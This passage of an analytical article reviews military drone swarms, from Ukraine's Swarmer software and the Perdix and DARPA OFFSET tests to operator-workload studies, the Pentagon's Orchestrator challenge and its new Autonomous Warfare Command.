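Ukraine's use of Swarmer's software offers practical evidence on these questions, although mostly from very small groups of drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using the software in combat. An officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, according to Ukrainska Pravda's summary of the story, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). The unit typically flew three drones. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor noted that others had flown up to eight and that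 tests had reached 25.

In a common arrangement, one drone scouts a Russian trench and plots a route while two others attack and calculate when to release their bombs. The attackers are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along the trench. The crew falls from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. That is still one person per drone, compared with DARPA's one commander for six drones.

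In Swarmer's system, people select targets and authorize strikes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian swarm drone AI startup secures $15 million in record defense investment*. In eNCA's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an AFP story from May 2026, Swarmer's other co-founder, Alex Fink, described two ways of working. Either the software brings several drones to an area and human pilots take over for the attack, or operators pick the targets and the drones strike by themselves. Fink said the technology could not yet be trusted to decide what counts as a valid target. Kupriienko's kill box gives the software a larger role, because it has to recognize the tanks it attacks. His example was hypothetical, but together the two founders' accounts leave the limit of the software's role less clear than either does alone.

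People disagree considerably about how widely such groups are flying. The company's mission counts are large. Kupriienko cited more than 70,000 operations in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), and a month later Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) reported over 82,000. By September 2026, the software had "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Fink and Westlake (2026) in *NATO Drones*.

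Ukrainian officials were more cautious. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI center, told AFP in the same May 2026 story that swarms were "currently in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said Ukraine had such projects but they were "not large-scale". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, the Fourth Law, makes competing kinds of drone autonomy, called swarms "totally overhyped". Both he and Swarmer, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2026, have a financial interest in how swarms are seen.

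The most likely explanation is that they are counting different things. In a mission that the software "supported", it may have flown several drones to an area and left the rest to people, so perhaps only a fraction of the 100,000 involved drones that divided up an attack. Kupriienko himself says that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread, even though he puts the limit for one swarm at 690 drones. Artem Veselov (2026) similarly concludes in *Drone Swarms*, an article for the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, that neither Ukraine nor Russia yet uses swarms at scale. He finds real swarm behavior in Swarmer's system, including drones that share out roles and react to losses, but only in small tactical groups.

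In March 2025, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that true autonomy, which the US military defines as reaching goals with little or no supervision in unpredictable conditions, was not yet present on the battlefield. By April 2026, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS judged that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", according to AFP, though her judgment was about a single system rather than a swarm.

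Some of the clearest recent progress has been in cargo delivery. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes drones that take off one after another and fly to a drop-off area without satellite navigation. An operator marks the area on a map, and the software plans routes that avoid collisions. One assault battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system, although the ministry did not give the number of flights. The operator still takes manual control for the last few minutes, and the drones rely on secure communications to navigate under jamming.

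## Perdix, OFFSET and one person directing many drones

In CODE, one person commanded six drones. Two other Pentagon programs of the same period, Perdix and OFFSET, aimed for a hundred or more, too many for anyone to steer one by one. In both, a person chose a task from a prepared list, and software assigned each drone its part.

### Perdix over China Lake

In October 2016, three Navy F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran the test with Naval Air Systems Command, and the Department of Defense announced it in January 2017. Each drone weighs 290 grams, has a wingspan of about 30 centimeters and can fly for at least 20 minutes.

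The announcement credited the drones with "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing" but didn't define the terms. William Roper, the office's director, had best explained collective decision-making before the test, in the Defense One story by Caroline Houck. He said that the drones set up radio links with one another after release. If their mission is to survey a field, they divide the work among themselves, and "all the user has to talk to is the swarm." So the drones decided together how to do a job that a person had chosen. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, operators call "plays" that the drones cannot change, so they can predict what the swarm will do.

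"Self-healing" most likely refers to the swarm as a group, not to drones repairing themselves. Roper said the swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or left. If one crashes, the others close the gap or take over its share of the work.

This is closer to the strict definition of a swarm than anything the Navy's boats did in 2014, but it makes heavy demands on the radios. Roper said every Perdix communicates with every other. A group of $n$ drones contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 for the 20 drones that flew together in Alaska in 2015 and 5,253 for the 103 at China Lake, almost 28 times as many pairs for about five times as many drones. Broadcasting each message to the whole group avoids most of that traffic, but the messages still compete for the same radio spectrum. The announcement doesn't mention jamming or how many messages got through.

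The announcement also leaves out how many of the 103 drones joined the swarm, how many failed, how long the group took to adjust to a loss, and how well it surveyed anything. The firmest result is that the drones' commercial parts withstood being ejected at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. The announcement gives no reliability rating. Before the test, Roper had told Defense One that the office still needed many more airdrops to establish one, and that a drone with a low rating would be a poor match for a critical mission.

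Roper also promised that humans would always be in the loop. Perdix was a surveillance drone, so the test involved no use of force for a human to approve. The operator chose a play and left the details to the drones.

### How OFFSET divided up a tactic

DARPA's OFFSET program (2017 to 2021) took the playbook into city streets, with drones and ground robots working together. It planned three missions of increasing size, which program manager Chung (2021), in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, listed as follows:

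| Mission | Robots | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an urban objective | 50 | 2 city blocks | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Conduct an urban raid | 100 | 4 city blocks | 1 to 2 hours |
| Seize key urban terrain | 250 | 8 city blocks | 4 to 6 hours |

DARPA wanted operators to be able to change tactics mid-mission. Defense One's *DARPA fast tracks drone swarm tech to fight with combat units* reported in November 2017 that the agency's goals included updating the swarm's tactics in less than a minute and generating more than three workable alternatives in that time.

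Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system. In Raytheon's, the operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain what happened when the commander wanted to inspect the outside of a building:

1. The commander selected the building and the "Surveil" tactic.
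2. A central program, the dispatcher, found the nearest free drones with suitable cameras. It needed four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 meters, planned its own route and flew to the building above the rooftops.
4. The drones inspecting the walls descended, often to within a few meters of the ground, and all five then returned to the launch area.

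The commander could also specify particular drones, but that took longer. The team did much of the work before takeoff, assembling tactics into a mission plan that the commander could start all at once or in phases.

The drones chose their own routes, but the dispatcher assigned the jobs and relayed the vehicles' positions. Bates and Quick would call it a single point of failure. It also depended on the cellular network linking the vehicles, which kept failing during the first hour and a half of the Raytheon team's two-hour shift on November 17, 2021. This technical fault did much of what an enemy would try to do by jamming the network. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle.

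The robots also had an easier time recognizing people than they would in a real city. DARPA put AprilTags, a kind of two-dimensional bar code, around the training sites to represent bombs, hostile fighters, civilians and useful information. A robot read a tag and looked up its meaning in a table, which triggered any required response. Bluetooth beacons on some tags let a robot disable a "hostile" or be disabled by one. In the third experiment, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020), human "swarm tacticians" chose new tactics as the robots reported what they had read.

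Using bar codes is a reasonable way to test coordination without first solving recognition. But civilians in a real street don't carry bar codes, so we can learn little from OFFSET about the task that Bolton, in Tucker's 2014 article, thought nobody should hand to a machine.

### Six experiments and "300+ total platforms"

DARPA counted six field experiments, but Chung's schedule shows that it canceled the fifth of the six it had numbered. The other five took place at Camp Roberts in California (2018), Fort Benning in Georgia and Camp Shelby in Mississippi (both 2019), Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State (2020), and Fort Campbell on the Tennessee–Kentucky border (November 2021). DARPA's list of sites also includes a fire department training center on Randall's Island in New York. That site isn't in Chung's schedule and probably accounts for the sixth experiment in DARPA's count.

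DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) advertised "300+ total platforms" for the last experiment. That number is the total of both teams' real robots, not the size of a single swarm, and virtual robots were listed separately. DARPA did not say that all the robots were moving at once. Raytheon's team had 183 vehicles (139 drones and 44 ground robots), although it had intended to bring at least 250. When the two teams ran their robots at the same time, they divided the town between them.

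Raytheon's team also seems to have been unable to carry out the planned four-to-six-hour mission. Its shifts at Fort Campbell lasted between one and three and a half hours, and its drones flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Keeping one drone in the air for the whole mission would take 12 to 36 batteries, and people changed them by hand.

Limited space could also make a swarm too large, however much attention its operator had. The vehicles' satellite positions could be wrong by up to five meters, so the team parked them five meters apart. At that spacing, 250 robots would cover about 6,250 square meters, most of a soccer field, and DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. Drones blocked one another as they took off and returned, then drained their batteries hovering while they searched for a clear path. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots first improved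 a group's performance and eventually made it worse.

### Can one person supervise a hundred robots?

The best evidence on whether one person can direct a swarm comes from Raytheon's team at Fort Campbell. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders over 12 shifts and concluded that the answer is yes. Rain forced four of those shifts into a hotel conference room, with only virtual vehicles.

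The commanders wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into an estimate of overall workload. A score of 60 or more meant overload, and 25 or less meant underload, or too little to do. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload and none showed underload. Adams and colleagues report the overload share as 3.2 percent, but it is 3.1 percent. They appear to have divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

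Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. On November 16, with distinguished visitors watching, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 percent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The highest estimate came when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still stuck and whether those flying back had finished their jobs or been knocked out. The longest unbroken overload, after the visitors had left, lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. In a battle, a commander could face several decisions about using force in that time.

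There are good reasons to treat the 3 percent cautiously:

- Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload, because their eye tracker didn't fit with the headset. They used an average from a model of a different task. A sudden flood of things to look at could not raise that part of the estimate, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job.
- The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.
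- Stress raised the estimates of physical effort on the visitors' day, so some of the recorded overload may not have been overload.

These errors don't all push the result in the same direction, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Both commanders had also helped develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do, and an infantry soldier may be able to do much less after a short course. The hundred robots in the title include simulated ones. On the main test days, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and added 30 to 125 simulated ones. Two commanders worked together to direct the largest group, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles.

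In an Oregon State University news release, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. Like a quarterback, the commander also had a team. One person can direct a hundred robots but needs others to help run them. At Fort Campbell, other people watched for safety, changed batteries and managed the vehicles, and somebody walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to "revive" disabled drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles on Northrop Grumman's team: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. Klunder's claim that the James River boats reduced the number of people needed from 40 to one similarly left out supporting staff.

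How many drones one operator can handle depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They tested the effect of changes in swarm size, which OFFSET's commanders constantly faced. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, reported the color of one that disappeared, and rated their workload.

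People tended to rate their workload for a group of a given size the same or higher when the previous clip had shown two more drones than when it had shown the same number. Several still said they felt relieved when the number dropped. Sudden increases of eight or more drones made people's answers less accurate. A commander who loses drones a few at a time may therefore have a higher workload than the smaller number would suggest. The task was much simpler than commanding a raid. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could do most such monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

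### The "telepathic" swarm

Tucker's September 2018 Defense One article, *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm*, began with the claim that a person with a brain chip could now pilot a swarm of drones or even advanced fighter jets.

The experiment behind the headline involved a paralyzed man named Nathan and three simulated aircraft. Justin Sanchez, who directed DARPA's biological technology office, said brain signals could control all three at once. In a 2015 experiment, a paralyzed woman with an implant had steered a single virtual F-35. Tucker thought the more important advance was that signals now also traveled from the simulated aircraft back to the operator's brain.

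"Swarm" is a stretch here. Three aircraft are enough to make a swarm according to the experts whom The Cipher Brief cites, but Sanchez described one person controlling three types of aircraft and said nothing about the aircraft coordinating with one another. The aircraft were also simulated, as the body of the article makes clear.

The word "telepathically" implies even more. Tucker compared the result to a "real telepathic conversation" with the aircraft about what was going on, what threats might be coming and what to do about them. Sanchez described something narrower, in which an aircraft could detect something and send a signal back to the brain. If the signal only identifies which of the three aircraft has found something, it carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits of information. That could be a very useful alert, but the operator wouldn't know from it whether the thing was a missile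 or a passenger plane. In his quoted remarks, Sanchez doesn't say how many different signals Nathan could tell apart, how often he was right, or how long a command took.

The two-way link is still the interesting part of the experiment. At Fort Campbell, the commander had the highest workload when trying to find out what had happened to the vehicles, and sending orders faster would not have helped with that. A brain implant would help only if it could carry back much more detail than Sanchez described.

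### From menus to plain language

In its latest attempt, the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million in January 2026 for software that would let troops use ordinary language to direct mixed groups of drones on land, at sea and in the air. The software is meant for commanders who can't spare a soldier for every drone. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group runs the contest, called the Orchestrator Prize Challenge, with the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the group, said troops should be able to state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors."

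Tucker had called the Navy's 2014 demonstration of robot boats a big breakthrough, but Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) described the boats as performing "very simple naval maneuvers." The article also described the challenge as making drones subordinate to a human "or at least to human judgment", and noted that the second phrase is closer to the Pentagon's actual policy.

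Plain language would be quicker to learn than a virtual-reality menu, but somewhat less predictable. An OFFSET tactic had fixed blanks to fill in, such as which building, which robots and what to do at the end. A Perdix operator knew that the drones couldn't change the play. An order such as "keep watch on the bridge, but stay away from the school" leaves the software to determine how far away is far enough, and whether watching the bridge matters more if the two conflict. The commander would need to see how the software had interpreted the order before the drones set off. With a hundred drones, checking that plan could become a large part of the work.

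The Pentagon has since reported progress, but no test results. In *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (November 2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted a US statement that the department had "advanced" its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software for one operator to command a mixed fleet. Sputnik reported that the related challenge began in January 2026, which matches the Orchestrator contest, and that the results would come after the program ends.

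### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Any such software will need an organization to train people to use it. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to help the armed forces adopt drones and other robots faster. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the target date for establishing it is October 1, 2027. The department still needs legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for the command under Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

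Hegseth also said each military department would begin introducing new job categories for work with autonomous systems. This addresses the lack of an occupational specialty for swarm operators, which Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team had noticed. The team expected existing specialists, such as the Army's drone operators, to take on the work.

Within a week of the announcement, Tucker (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command had precedents in the Patriot air-defense missile system and Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began by using AI to pick out objects in drone video.

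Human supervision did not stop the highly automated Patriot system from shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CNAS (2017), the think tank where Scharre worked when Tucker quoted him, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. A swarm commander might have a harder task than the Patriot crews, whose weapon had the well-defined job of shooting down aircraft and missiles. The commander might have a hundred vehicles doing several jobs at once, some of them out of contact, and would have to notice which one was about to make a mistake.
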